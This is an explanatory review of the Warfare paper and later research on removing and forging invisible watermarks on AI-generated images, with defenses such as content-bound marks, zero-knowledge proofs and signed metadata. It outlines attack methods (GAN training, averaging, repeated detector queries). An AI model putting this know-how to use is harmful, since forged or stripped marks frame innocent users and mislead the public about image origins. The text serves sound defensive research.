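# Warfare (Li et al., 2023): removing and forging the watermarks on AI-generated images

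## How do invisible image watermarks work, and how does Warfare attack them?

An invisible watermark is a faint signal in an image that people cannot see but a matching decoder can read. Companies that run AI image generators add watermarks so that anyone with the decoder can later establish where an image came from. A platform can use the watermark to recognize that an AI model made the image, and if the watermark carries enough information, the company can also trace the image to the account that requested it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) reports that Google has marked more than ten billion images and video frames with its own system.

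Both uses suffer if outsiders can remove the mark or put it on something else. In *Warfare*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that outsiders can do both with a single method and need only watermarked images from the provider. The researchers, most of them at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore or Chongqing University, first posted the paper on 27 September 2023 as *Towards the Vulnerability of Watermarking Artificial Intelligence Generated Content* and later renamed it after the method. The February 2025 version added a faster variant, Warfare-Plus, and tests against a watermark called Stable Signature.

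### Embedder, message and decoder

The embedder writes a message into the picture, a string of, say, 32 bits that identifies a provider or one of its users. The decoder takes any picture and outputs a string of the same length. That string should closely match the message if the picture is watermarked, and should match it no better than a random guess otherwise.

Li and colleagues' main target is StegaStamp, which Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) designed to hide hyperlinks in printed photographs so that a phone camera could follow them. Its embedder is a neural network that takes a picture and 100 bits and computes a residual, a faint pattern that it adds to the picture. A second network, the decoder, reads the bits back. Tancik and colleagues trained the two together and applied simulated damage (warping, blur, colour shifts, noise, JPEG compression) to the pictures before decoding, so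 the embedder learned patterns that survive printing and photography. The decoder got 98.7% of the bits right on average across 1,890 photographs of printouts and screens. The training also uses a critic, a network that predicts whether a picture carries a message, and penalises the embedder when the critic can tell. This penalty is one of four terms in the training objective, so it encourages undetectable patterns but does not guarantee them.

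StegaStamp is a post hoc watermark, meaning that it is added after the image is made. A provider can use this kind of watermark with any generator, and give each user a different message, without changing the generator. SynthID-Image is also post hoc. Li and colleagues had no access to it and guessed that it worked similarly to StegaStamp. Gowal and colleagues have since confirmed the general layout, an encoder that acts on the finished image and a corresponding decoder.

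Post hoc watermarks are easy to disable when the generator's code is public. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Stable Signature* that anyone running the open-source Stable Diffusion model could switch off its watermark by disabling one line of code. They propose an in-generation watermark, which the image generator itself produces. Stable Diffusion and similar models compose a picture in a compressed form, and a final network expands it into pixels. Fernandez and colleagues briefly retrain only that final network, so that a fixed watermark decoder extracts the same 48-bit message from every picture it produces. No separate line of code adds this watermark, so users can't disable it in the same way. However, a provider who wants a different message for each user must retrain a copy of the final network for each one, which takes about a minute of computing per copy.

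(Li and colleagues call in-generation watermarks "prior" methods. They are not consistent about it: their experiments list Stable Signature as post hoc, although their own survey of the field describes its approach as prior.)

The difference between the two kinds matters less to someone who sees only the finished pictures than to the provider, because with either kind, all of a user's pictures can carry the same message.

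### When an image counts as watermarked

Decoders make mistakes, particularly after someone has cropped or compressed a picture, so a provider cannot insist on a perfect match. Call the true message $m$, the decoded string $m'$ and their length $L$. Li and colleagues count the positions at which the two strings differ, a number known as the Hamming distance (HD), and let the image pass if

$$\mathrm{HD}(m, m') \le (1-\tau)L.$$

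Here $\tau$ is the detection threshold, which Warfare sets at 80%. An image counts as watermarked if its bit accuracy, the share of message bits that the decoder reads correctly, is at least 80%.

How often an innocent picture passes depends heavily on the length of the message. Suppose that the decoder's output on an unmarked picture amounts to a series of fair coin flips. The number of matching bits then follows the binomial distribution, and the false positive rate, the share of unmarked images that the detector wrongly calls watermarked, is

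$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{1}{2^{L}}\sum_{k=0}^{\lfloor (1-\tau)L \rfloor}\binom{L}{k}.$$

With 32 bits, $(1-\tau)L$ is 6.4, so the decoder may get at most 6 bits wrong and must get 26 right. Of the 4.29 billion possible strings, 1,149,017 lie that close to the message, which works out at about one unmarked picture in 3,700. With 8 bits the allowance is 1.6, hence one error, and 9 of the 256 possible strings pass. Chance alone therefore produces a "watermark" 3.5% of the time. The same sum for the message lengths that Li and colleagues used in their main experiments gives:

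| Message length | Errors allowed | Matches needed | Unmarked images that pass by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0 | 4 | 6.3% (1 in 16) |
| 8 bits | 1 | 7 | 3.5% (1 in 28) |
| 16 bits | 3 | 13 | 1.1% (1 in 94) |
| 32 bits | 6 | 26 | 0.027% (1 in 3,700) |
| 48 bits | 9 | 39 | 0.0008% (1 in 131,000) |

A platform that checked a million unmarked pictures a day against one 8-bit message would wrongly flag about 35,000 of them. That error rate is too high for a provenance service, so the shortest messages are useful only as laboratory cases. Even the threshold in the 48-bit row is lenient by watermark designers' standards. Fernandez and colleagues require 41 of 48 bits to match, to keep false positives below one in a million, while the 80% rule requires only 39.

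A lower threshold makes it easier to pass off a forged watermark and harder to remove a real one. Warfare uses 80%, which is somewhat low and so somewhat favors forgery over removal.

The false positive rate is higher when a provider wants to know which user made a picture, because it has to compare the decoded string with every user's message, and each comparison is another chance of an accidental match. With $N$ users, the rate is roughly $N$ times the single-message rate while that product is small. This is why Fernandez and colleagues require 44 matches for a thousand users instead of the 41 they require for one. At 32 bits and an 80% threshold, an unmarked picture would have about a 23% chance of matching at least one of a thousand users with random messages.

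The other complication is that the formula treats the bits read from unmarked pictures as fair, independent coin flips. Fernandez and colleagues found that their decoder's bits were heavily biased and correlated with one another, and they had to correct for this before the formula held. Li and colleagues report average bit accuracies but no false positive rates. Their clean test faces, after light edits such as a change of contrast, matched the message on about 52% of bits, close to the 50% expected from guessing. That is somewhat reassuring, but an average cannot show whether the bits are correlated, which would produce extra false alarms.

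### Removal, forgery and the workshop's claim

Removal means changing a watermarked image so that the decoder no longer finds the message. In Li and colleagues' scenario, a user removes the watermark from images made under their own account and can then ignore the provider's terms of use without being traced. Forgery means making an image that never had the watermark pass as watermarked. The attacker adds a victim's watermark to a harmful image made by another model or a person, then circulates it, so the provider decodes the message and blames the victim.

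The verification rule makes forgery harder than removal. To remove a 32-bit message, an attacker has to corrupt at least seven bits, and merely scrambling the signal corrupts about sixteen. Forging one requires getting at least 26 bits right, which scrambling can't do.

This is close to what experts thought at the time. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI*, Barrett, Boyd et al. (2023) summarise a workshop that Google held with Stanford University and the University of Wisconsin-Madison on 27 June 2023. They write that simple transformations remove a watermark quite easily, but that inserting one into unmarked content "seems harder for the attacker", especially where a secret key is involved. They conclude that watermarks are useful where people have little incentive to remove them, and write that existing schemes hold up only as long as the attacker has no access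 to the detection algorithm.

Li and colleagues quote both remarks and dispute them. They argue that an attacker without any access to the detector can both remove and forge the mark. Their word for the workshop's view, "consensus", is rather strong. Barrett and colleagues wrote "seems", called for a deeper investigation of when watermarks are useful, and noted in the same monograph that other researchers had already forged the marks on AI-written text.

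How much of the claim Warfare could refute also depends on what "secret key" means. *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) defines a secret-key scheme as one whose detection algorithm needs some private information to run. StegaStamp meets this broad definition if the provider keeps the decoder private, and a successful forgery against it is then a fair counterexample. Cryptographers usually mean something narrower, a key that makes the mark look random to anyone without it. StegaStamp and Stable Signature have no such key, so an attack on them does not refute the narrower claim.

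### What the attacker has

Li and colleagues assume an images-only attacker, which they call "black-box". This attacker has watermarked images but not the embedder or decoder, and doesn't know the image generator or the type of watermark. For removal, the attacker collects images through their own account. For forgery, they collect images the victim has posted on social media, where people often tag the service that made a picture. The service watermarks every image, so the attacker never sees a clean original. Li and colleagues say earlier removal attacks needed clean images or details of the scheme, or took a long time per image.

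Warfare also relies heavily on the assumption that the provider assigns each user one fixed string, so all the pictures in the attacker's collection carry the same message. The attacker does not need to know the string, only that it does not change.

Warfare uses a public image model. For watermarked faces, Li and colleagues chose a model already trained on the same collection of celebrity photographs that the test pictures came from. So the attacker has no clean originals, but does have a model trained on many similar clean pictures. Someone attacking a service with more varied output might not find such a closely matched model.

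### Crossing from one set of images to the other

A provider's decoder normally works "blind", meaning that it receives only the picture in question, with no original to compare it with. Blind detection can work only if watermarking detectably shifts the distribution of images, so that watermarked pictures differ as a group from unmarked ones. Gowal and colleagues say this of their own system. Warfare also assumes that an outsider can learn the difference from examples, without the decoder, and then train a network to move pictures from one group to the other.

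That bet is a good one for many watermarks, though not for every conceivable one. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, trained an image classifier to recognise watermarked pictures, and it quickly learned to do so for every existing scheme they tried. It failed on their own. Their scheme steers the random noise from which a diffusion model, an image model that works by removing noise step by step, starts each picture. A cryptographic key determines the pattern in that noise, and without the key no efficient procedure should be able to tell the pattern from ordinary randomness. So a difference can exist for whoever holds the key and still be out of reach for everybody else. (The proof needs stricter parameters than Gunn and colleagues used in practice, and they warn against relying on the scheme where undetectability is critical.)

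To learn how watermarked and unmarked images differ, a network needs examples of both, but the attacker has only watermarked ones. Ordinary photographs from the web would probably make a poor contrast, because the network could separate them from the service's output by subject or style without learning anything about the watermark. Warfare therefore makes substitutes from the watermarked images themselves. It adds strong noise to each image, then uses a public diffusion model to reconstruct a clean-looking version. The noise destroys the watermark, so the decoder finds no message in the result. The reconstruction keeps the broad content but loses detail, and a face may visibly become a different face. This makes the method a poor removal attack on its own, but the reconstructions can still serve as examples of unmarked images.

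The attacker then trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks with opposed objectives. The generator alters a picture, and the discriminator scores whether a picture belongs to a target set. For removal, the generator receives watermarked pictures, and the target set consists of the unmarked stand-ins. Training adjusts the generator to make its output harder to distinguish from the stand-ins, and adjusts the discriminator to detect any remaining differences. StegaStamp is trained with its critic in a similar way, but here the attacker controls both networks.

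Left to itself, this pressure would turn the input into some other picture altogether, since the stand-ins differ from the watermarked images in many ways besides the mark. Li and colleagues counter it with a penalty for changing the picture, which they measure both pixel by pixel and with a score that approximates how different two images look to people. In outline, training makes the following sum as small as it can:

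$$\text{(distance from the target set, as the discriminator scores it)} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{(change to the picture)}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between removing the watermark and preserving the image. If $\lambda$ is very large, the generator returns its input unchanged, including the watermark, and if it is very small, the generator removes the watermark but its output no longer resembles the input.

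This sum has no term for the message, and the discriminator isn't given any information about which of the many differences between the two sets is the watermark. A likely reason the generator still finds it is that the penalty is large for visible changes and small for faint ones. Watermarks are designed to be about as faint as their makers can manage, so that users will accept them, and altering them therefore adds little to the penalty. This doesn't guarantee that the generator will change the watermark.

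Forgery uses the same method as removal, but the attacker exchanges the two sets, so that the generator receives the unmarked stand-ins and the watermarked pictures become the target. The penalty now keeps the output close to the stand-in, so the easiest way to pass the discriminator is to add the faint trace that all the victim's pictures share. The generator learns to reproduce the whole trace without the attacker ever decoding it, and after training it can add the trace to new clean pictures. A generator trained on one user's pictures therefore forges only that user's message, unless the attacker gathers more examples and retrains it.

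Once trained, the generator processes each image in a single pass, without a diffusion model. Li and colleagues claim that Warfare is thousands of times faster than diffusion-based attacks, but this comparison covers only this last stage, not the preparation.

### What Warfare-Plus changed

Preparing the training data was the slow part, because the diffusion model had to reconstruct every picture in the attacker's collection. The attack also depended on this step removing the watermark. If a watermark survived the heavy noise and reconstruction, its message would remain in the reconstructed pictures, and the GAN would have no unmarked examples to learn from.

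Warfare-Plus skips the reconstruction. Instead, Li and colleagues use unprompted pictures from an openly available image generator as the stand-ins, and leave the rest of the method unchanged. They measured an 80 to 85% reduction in total time. The result also shows that the stand-ins don't have to depict the same things as the watermarked pictures, and that a reasonably similar set of unmarked images is enough. It is less clear how similar the images must be, because Li and colleagues tested Warfare-Plus on watermarked output from one version of Stable Diffusion, with stand-ins from an earlier version of the same model and no prompts for either set. They did not test the harder case of a provider whose generator has no closely related public model.

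## Did the claim hold up in later tests, and what defends against the attack?

The best independent check on Warfare comes from Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025), who were building a rival attack. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, they trained Warfare to forge four post hoc watermarks (CIN, MBRS, TrustMark and Video Seal). All but one of the researchers work at Meta, which also makes Video Seal. For each watermark, they gave Warfare 1,000 images marked with the same message, then measured bit accuracy on 100 forged images. They compared Warfare with their own attack, which needs a single marked image, and with one that averages 100 marked images to estimate the watermark.

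| Attack | Marked images used | CIN | MBRS | TrustMark | Video Seal | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfare | 1,000 | 93% | 50% | 53% | 74% | 39.6 dB |
| Averaging | 100 | 100% | 91% | 61% | 59% | 26.2 dB |
| Souček and colleagues, full strength | 1 | 100% | 83% | 61% | 83% | 31.3 dB |
| Souček and colleagues, light version | 1 | 99% | 75% | 56% | 75% | 39.3 dB |

Warfare worked well on the CIN watermark and partly on Video Seal. It did no better than guessing on MBRS and hardly better on TrustMark. Simply averaging images, which took no training and used a tenth as many images, beat Warfare on three of the four watermarks.

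The last column favors Warfare. PSNR measures how close a forged picture stays to the picture it started from:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MSE is the mean squared change in pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 255. Warfare's 39.6 dB corresponds to a typical change of under 3 steps on that scale, and averaging's 26.2 dB to more than 12. A stronger edit can carry more of the watermark, so the accuracies in the table aren't directly comparable.

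### Why did averaging do better?

The light version of Souček and colleagues' attack changes images about as much as Warfare does, which makes the comparison fairer. On Video Seal, the two perform about the same, at 75% and 74%. Warfare's gentler edits therefore account for roughly all of its deficit on Video Seal.

That explanation fails for MBRS, where the light version still gets 75% and Warfare gets 50%. Averaging recovers 91% of the MBRS message, so the marked pictures share a strong common trace, which is what Warfare is supposed to learn. Warfare's failure here is therefore only weak evidence that MBRS is secure.

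Too little data is a plausible cause. Li and colleagues used ten times as many images in their main experiments on celebrity faces, and faces vary far less than the photographs in this test. But Souček and colleagues ran Warfare with only one amount of data, so their results can't separate the effects of less data and different watermarks. They also didn't test StegaStamp or Stable Signature. The test shows that Warfare doesn't transfer reliably to new watermarks with 1,000 images, but it doesn't show how well Warfare would do with 10,000.

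### When 74% is enough

Under Li and colleagues' 80% rule, a picture that matches on 74% of its bits doesn't count as watermarked. But a provider with a long message has no reason to use that rule. In *Video Seal*, Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues (2024) recommend setting the threshold by the false positive rate instead. Their message has 96 bits, so 74% is about 71 matches. If each bit of an unmarked picture has an independent 50% chance of matching, about 1.4 unmarked pictures in a million would reach that number.

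A provider that tolerates one false positive in a million would require 72 matches, one more than the average Warfare forgery achieves. If it tolerated one in 100,000, it would require 70, and the average forgery would pass. Individual forgeries vary, so some would probably pass the stricter test too.

Video Seal also has a later version, and Souček and colleagues don't say which one they attacked. *Pixel Seal* (2025) compares both versions, and its figures for the later one fit a 256-bit message. For a message of that length, 74% is 189 matching bits, and fewer than one unmarked picture in 100 trillion would match that many by chance. The one-in-a-million threshold is 167 matches, or 65%, so Warfare's 74% would be a clear success against the later version.

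Longer messages therefore let a forger get more bits wrong at the same false positive rate, but some weak results still fail. TrustMark's message has 100 bits, and about three in ten unmarked pictures would match at least 53 of them by chance.

### Content-awareness in the embedder and the decoder

How easily a mark can be copied depends largely on whether it is content-aware, meaning that the signal depends on the image that carries it. Suppose the embedder adds a pattern $w$ to picture $x$ to carry message $m$. We can split the pattern into a part common to all pictures and a part specific to this one:

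$$w(x,m) = s(m) + r(x,m).$$

Averaging many marked pictures blurs out their content and the picture-specific parts $r$, leaving the common part $s$. CIN and MBRS add nearly the same pattern to every picture, so averaging recovers almost the whole mark. Video Seal's pattern varies a lot from picture to picture, and averaging reaches only 59%. Warfare does better than averaging on Video Seal, possibly because its generator takes the picture as input and can in principle learn how the pattern depends on content.

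A varying watermark pattern doesn't help much if the decoder doesn't depend on the image, because an attacker can copy the whole pattern from one image to another. Souček and colleagues found this weakness in Video Seal, where their single-image attack reaches 83%. They suggest that TrustMark resists the attack because its embedder and decoder both depend on the image.

In a control that supports this, Souček and colleagues had each real embedder mark a plain gray image, then moved the resulting pattern to ordinary photographs. The Video Seal decoder read 83% of the bits correctly, and the TrustMark decoder 54%. The patterns were very faint, which may have contributed to TrustMark's low figure. They recommend training decoders to reject patterns that come from a different picture, but did not build such a decoder.

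Content-awareness doesn't protect as well against removal. The same researchers cut TrustMark's bit accuracy to 60%, and a diffusion-based method cut it to 56%. By contrast, averaging was the only removal attack they tried that cut CIN's bit accuracy below 82% (to 39%), but three of the four forgery attacks in the table copied the watermark almost perfectly. A provider that tests only whether its watermark survives editing therefore won't learn how easily others can forge it, as *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) also points out.

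### What other attacks have achieved

Forgery has worked against a commercial system. In *WMCopier*, Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025) used only images from Amazon's generator to forge its watermark on 400 pictures from other sources. Amazon's public detector flagged 99 to 100% of the pictures in each of four test sets, compared with 28 to 42% when the watermark was forged by averaging. Dong and colleagues reported the problem to Amazon, which released an update on 28 March 2025 that it said made detection more robust. The paper gives no figures for the attack after the update.

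Dong and colleagues' attack failed against Tree-Ring, a semantic watermark, with none of their forgeries passing its detector at a 1% false positive rate. Semantic watermarks shape the content of a generated image instead of adding a faint pattern to its pixels. Tree-Ring places a pattern in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts, and its detector runs the model backwards to recover that noise. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller et al., 2025) describes other methods that successfully forged and removed semantic watermarks, using a single watermarked image and an unrelated model.

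Souček and colleagues did not test Warfare's removal attack, but other work strongly supports the broader claim that outsiders can remove invisible watermarks. *Forging Tree-Ring* highlights a proof by Zhao and colleagues that adding noise to an image's compressed representation and then regenerating the image removes pixel-level watermarks.

The idea behind the proof is that enough noise makes marked and unmarked pictures statistically hard to tell apart, and no later processing can restore the difference. If the mark shifts the representation by a distance $\Delta$ and the added Gaussian noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then the share of marked pictures that any detector can catch is at most

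$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR}) + \Delta/\sigma\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma$ equal to $\Delta$ and a false positive rate of one in a million, even a perfect detector would catch only about one marked picture in 11,000. A faint mark has a small $\Delta$, so a little noise is enough. Semantic watermarks change the whole picture, and drowning them takes so much noise that the picture changes too. The proof guarantees that the mark disappears, but not that the picture keeps its detail.

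Shamshad and colleagues, who won a watermark removal competition at the NeurIPS 2024 machine learning conference, reported removing 95.7% of the marks with little loss of image quality. In *PP-Mark*, Ko and Kim (2026) regenerated marked pictures and then detected the Stable Signature watermark and the older HiDDeN watermark in only 1 to 6% of them. Detection of the TrustMark watermark fell from 85% to 39% as they increased the noise. Their own watermark, which is placed in the noise that a picture is generated from, survived in 98% of pictures.

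### Using several messages

Warfare and averaging both need a collection of pictures with the same message, so one defense is to vary the message. Dong and colleagues tested this defense against their own attack. The provider draws each picture's message at random from a pool, and the detector accepts any message in the pool. With 10 messages, 79 to 97% of forgeries passed, depending on the type of picture. With 100 messages, 73 to 78% passed. When they quadrupled their collection to 20,000 images, which they estimate would cost about $800, the pass rate rose to 93 to 96%. These results suggest that the defense mainly makes an attack more expensive.

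These figures may overstate the attack's success, however, because every extra message adds another chance of an accidental match. If the messages are random and 32 bits long, an unmarked picture will match the closest one on about 72% of its bits. The forgeries matched on 70 to 73%. Dong and colleagues set their threshold for a 5% false positive rate, but they don't say whether they raised it to allow for the pool of messages, or which watermark they used in this experiment. If they kept the threshold for a single message, many of the reported successes could be accidental matches.

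The main drawback of the defense is that the provider has to make that adjustment. If the provider also wants to identify users, each user needs a separate pool, so a thousand users would require 100,000 comparisons per picture. This is practical only with long messages.

### Does a forged semantic watermark give itself away?

Someone who forges a semantic watermark usually has to recover the starting noise with a substitute for the provider's model. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings*, argue that this always leaves an error. Their bound on the smallest achievable error is

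$$D_{\min}(R) \ge D_{\text{irr}} + \sigma^2\, 2^{-2(R - I_{\text{pen}})}.$$

Here $R$ is the amount of information the attacker extracts about the noise, $\sigma^2$ is the noise's variance, and $I_{\text{pen}}$ is a penalty for using the wrong model. More information shrinks the second term but not $D_{\text{irr}}$, which measures the mismatch between the two models. The derivation treats the noise as Gaussian. If the models are identical, $D_{\text{irr}}$ is zero, although Lee and colleagues say that running a model backwards always introduces some error.

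The error lies in the recovered noise, so the forged picture can still look flawless. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues attacked the Gaussian Shading scheme on a model quite different from their substitute, and the detector still accepted 88% of the forgeries. The bound offers a way to spot forgeries by measuring how far the recovered noise is from the provider's original. In their tests, a measure based on the noise's overall direction ranked a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine picture over 90% of the time in every setting.

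In *Reject and Report*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from the same measure. It flagged only 20 to 24% of one kind of forgery made with the provider's own model, and it wrongly flagged 97 to 98% of genuine pictures after they were blurred. Wang and colleagues were promoting a competing defense, but a detector with that many false alarms is unusable because blurred pictures are common online.

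### Tying the mark to what the picture shows

Wang and colleagues' alternative, Tripwire-WM, builds on undetectable watermarks such as the one by Gunn and colleagues. Undetectable watermarks should defeat Warfare, because a discriminator can't learn to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, but they don't stop an attacker from copying the noise used to generate one marked picture into another.

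Each number in the starting noise has a sign and a magnitude, and the existing watermarks use only the signs. Tripwire-WM uses the magnitudes to store a 128-bit summary of what the picture shows. Because the summary is needed before the final picture is generated, the system first generates a draft, summarizes it, and then generates the final picture from noise that contains the summary. The detector later compares the stored summary with the picture. A forger who copies the noise also copies the original picture's summary, which won't match the new content, so the detector can report an attempted forgery to the provider. An ordinary detector would either accept the picture or treat it as unmarked.

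Wang and colleagues let the attacker use the provider's own model. Tripwire-WM rejected and reported every forgery that copied a mark onto an existing picture. It accepted at most 1.8% of forgeries that generated a new picture from the copied noise, compared with up to 46.2% for SemBind, an earlier defense. It accepted at least 99% of genuine pictures, with a false positive rate of one in a million. Tripwire-WM generates every picture twice, which roughly doubles the time before release. The provider must also keep the network that writes the summaries secret, with no cryptographic guarantee that it will stay secret.

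*IRIS* (2026) takes a similar approach and reads a content-dependent code from the picture at verification. Genuine pictures scored about 0.85, above the threshold of 0.209, and three kinds of forgery scored below it on each of six example prompts, though six prompts are only an illustration. The mark also survived regeneration, which destroys most pixel-level watermarks.

### Letting anyone check the mark

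All these defenses keep the detector or its key private, so the public has to trust whoever runs the check. If an ordinary detector is published, an attacker can forge a watermark by adjusting a picture until it passes. When Ko and Kim gave an attacker full access to six existing detectors, every forgery passed all six.

Ko and Kim's own system, PP-Mark, attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each picture. This cryptographic proof shows that the producer derived the watermark from its secret key, without revealing the key. The proof also includes a fingerprint of the exact pixels, so it can't be moved to another picture. To save time, PP-Mark checks only 32 of the watermark's 1,000 positions, chosen unpredictably. If 125 positions were wrong, the check would miss all of them about 1.3% of the time. No forgery in Ko and Kim's tests passed the full check.

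Each proof takes about 17 seconds to produce and occupies 2.81 megabytes, which may be more than the picture. Ko and Kim acknowledge that an ordinary digital signature is simpler and sufficient if people trust the signer and only want to know whether the pixels have changed. The proof adds evidence that the producer embedded the watermark. Like a signature, it stops matching once someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The verifier can then use PP-Mark's statistical score, but 76% of forgeries passed that check when the attacker had full access to the score.

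## What do these attacks mean for watermarks as a safeguard against misuse?

Forgery damages the value of watermarks as evidence more than removal does. If people can forge a watermark, detecting one is weaker evidence that an image is AI-generated. Removal makes it less safe to conclude that an image with no detected watermark isn't AI-generated, but the lack of a watermark was already weak evidence of that.

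### When a detector finds nothing

A negative result shows only that the detector couldn't find one provider's watermark. The picture might be a photograph, come from a model that adds no watermark, or have had its watermark removed. How much removal matters depends on how many AI pictures had no watermark to begin with.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform receives 700 photographs, 200 pictures from AI services that add a watermark, and 100 from AI models that don't. If nobody removes a watermark, a perfect detector flags all 200 watermarked pictures, and the other 100 AI pictures make up 12.5% of the 800 left unflagged. If users remove the watermark from 20 pictures, that share rises to 14.6%. The check is still worth running, since AI pictures made up 30% of the total before it. But even if nobody removed a watermark, a viewer who assumed that every unflagged picture was real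 would be wrong about one in eight.

Removal matters more to a provider that wants to trace offenders, such as the users Li and colleagues describe who sell pictures against the terms of service or spread fake news. These users have the strongest reason to remove the mark, so even if few users remove it, those few could include most of the people the provider is looking for.

### When a detector finds a mark

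Without forgery, a positive result is very strong evidence. Let $\alpha$ be the false positive rate and $d$ the share of marked pictures that the detector recognizes. Let $\varphi$ be the probability that, if this picture did not come from the provider, someone has successfully forged the mark on it. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the picture came from the provider by about

$$\frac{d}{\alpha+\varphi}.$$

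With no forgery and a false positive rate $\alpha$ of one in a million, the factor is close to a million. If $\varphi$ is 10%, the factor is below ten, however small $\alpha$ is. Designers measure $\alpha$ on pictures that nobody has attacked, so a low false positive rate does not protect against forgery.

Few people would bother to forge a watermark on a holiday photo, so for most pictures $\varphi$ is tiny and a positive result remains good evidence. But $\varphi$ is much larger for a picture that could ruin someone, so positive results are least reliable in the disputes where people most want to rely on them.

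The victim of a forged watermark may be the provider, which gets blamed for a harmful picture its model never produced, or a photographer. Wang and colleagues warn that a forger can discredit a real photograph by making it look AI-generated. This adds to the "liar's dividend", the advantage liars gain when people know convincing fakes exist. They illustrate this by copying a watermark onto real photographs from a US military image library.

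Someone may be able to discredit a real photograph without forging a watermark. According to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT images*, when the company's verification tool finds one of its signals, this indicates that the content was "generated by, or exported from, OpenAI tools". If a tool marks every export, a real photograph passed through it for a trivial edit could come out with a genuine mark. A positive result would then correctly indicate that the image came from the tool, but it would be misleading as evidence that the scene was AI-generated.

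On the same help page, OpenAI also describes the result more cautiously, as confirmation that the file contains a signal associated with OpenAI. That is true even of a file with a forged signal. On the verification page, OpenAI makes a stronger claim, that its signals will be detected only if its tools processed the file and a signal remains, which holds only as long as nobody can forge the signals.

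A news agency could also use watermarks to certify genuine photographs. Forgery would then make a fake look authentic, and removal would make a real photograph look suspect. Forgery would do the more direct harm, because the agency would be asking people to believe a picture because it carries the mark.

### One mark per user, or one per provider?

Framing one user, as in Li and colleagues' scenario, is possible only if the provider gives each user a different message and the attacker has enough of the victim's pictures, although the researchers could adapt an already trained generator to a new message with 50 to 100 pictures. If all of a provider's pictures carry the same message, the attacker can generate as many examples as they can pay for, which would remove the lack of data that may have held Warfare back in Souček and colleagues' test. But the forged mark would then point to the company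 rather than to an individual.

The public tools check whether an image came from a particular company's generator. OpenAI's looks for a watermark "that originates from OpenAI". In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) describes a research demo for checking whether Meta AI made an image. Amazon's detector, which Dong and colleagues fooled, also checked for images from the company's own generator. A mark could still contain an account code that only the provider reads. Gowal and colleagues write that they adapt the information in Google's SynthID mark to "different generative models, users and deployment scenarios", which is compatible with a mark that contains an account code or one that doesn't.

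European guidance favors a shared mark. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2026) explains that the marking duty focuses on how content came about, "not on who created the content". It adds that providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose, which probably rules out a message that identifies one account. A company might still add a user code for another purpose, if data protection law allows it, but the required mark does not need one.

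Framing a particular user is therefore probably a less realistic threat than Li et al. suggest, at least in Europe. Passing off pictures as a company's output, or as AI-made, is more realistic.

In one respect, attackers now have an easier task than Li and colleagues assumed. Their attacker never sees the detector's result, but anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's tool, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* announced on 31 July 2026 that developers could run the check from their own software. A forger with access to such a tool can test each attempt and keep one that passes. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of passing, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. A low average success rate may therefore be enough for someone who needs only one picture. Limits on the number of checks make this harder, particularly if the provider also watches for repeated near-copies.

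### Is an imperfect watermark still worth having?

Li and colleagues conclude that existing watermarking schemes are "not reliable" and that researchers need to find more robust ones. They acknowledge in their impact statement that malicious users could adopt the attack, but argue that it can also help people design better watermarks. Their conclusion is broader than their experiments support, because they tested only a few schemes and Warfare later failed on some others. The conclusion is reasonable if "reliable" means good enough to convict someone of making a particular picture.

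Gowal and colleagues at Google write that perfect security is impossible, so they aimed to make the main attacks "as difficult and expensive as possible". A watermark that meets this standard still identifies AI-generated images shared by people who don't know about it or don't care, and it can label large numbers of ordinary pictures that nobody wants to disguise. Participants in the 2023 workshop that Li and colleagues set out to dispute held much the same view.

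The computing time Warfare needs would put off someone who wants to alter one picture, but not someone who wants to alter thousands, because most of it is spent before the first picture is processed. In Li and colleagues' test on Stable Signature, Warfare-Plus took about 6.6 hours to prepare and run for removal and 8.7 hours for forgery. Processing 10,000 pictures accounted for less than two seconds of that.

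The risk is greater when users share a watermark message, because a network trained by one person would work for all of them. Its maker could give it to people with no technical skill, and the watermark would then stop only those who never looked for such a tool. That could still be most users, but laboratory attacks can't show how many people would look for one.

When companies share a watermarking method, watermarks become easier to check, but a flaw in the method could affect several companies at once. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's effort to spread SynthID. Neither Li and colleagues' experiments nor the forgery tests by Souček, Dong and their colleagues included SynthID, so they don't show whether it has such a flaw.

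### Signed metadata and provider records

Providers can supplement the watermark with C2PA, an open standard for attaching a signed statement of origin to a file. The provider signs the statement with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, an outsider can't produce a valid statement for a different picture. However, the statement is easy to remove because it is separate from the picture itself, and a screenshot doesn't copy it.

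Pictures from ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API carry both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark. OpenAI says the metadata can hold more detail, while the watermark can remain detectable when the metadata is gone. Providers can also keep copies of the pictures they generate, or fingerprints, which are short descriptions of a picture that can be used to search for close matches.

| | Watermark | Signed metadata | Provider's records |
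|---|---|---|---|
| After a screenshot | Often survives | Disappears | A close match may remain |
| Removal by an outsider | Possible for many schemes | Easy | Outsiders can't delete the record, but heavy edits may prevent a match |
| Forgery by an outsider | Possible for some schemes | Requires the signing key | Requires access to the records, or getting the service to output the picture |
| Main blind spot | Copied marks | Files without metadata | Pictures that the provider didn't record |

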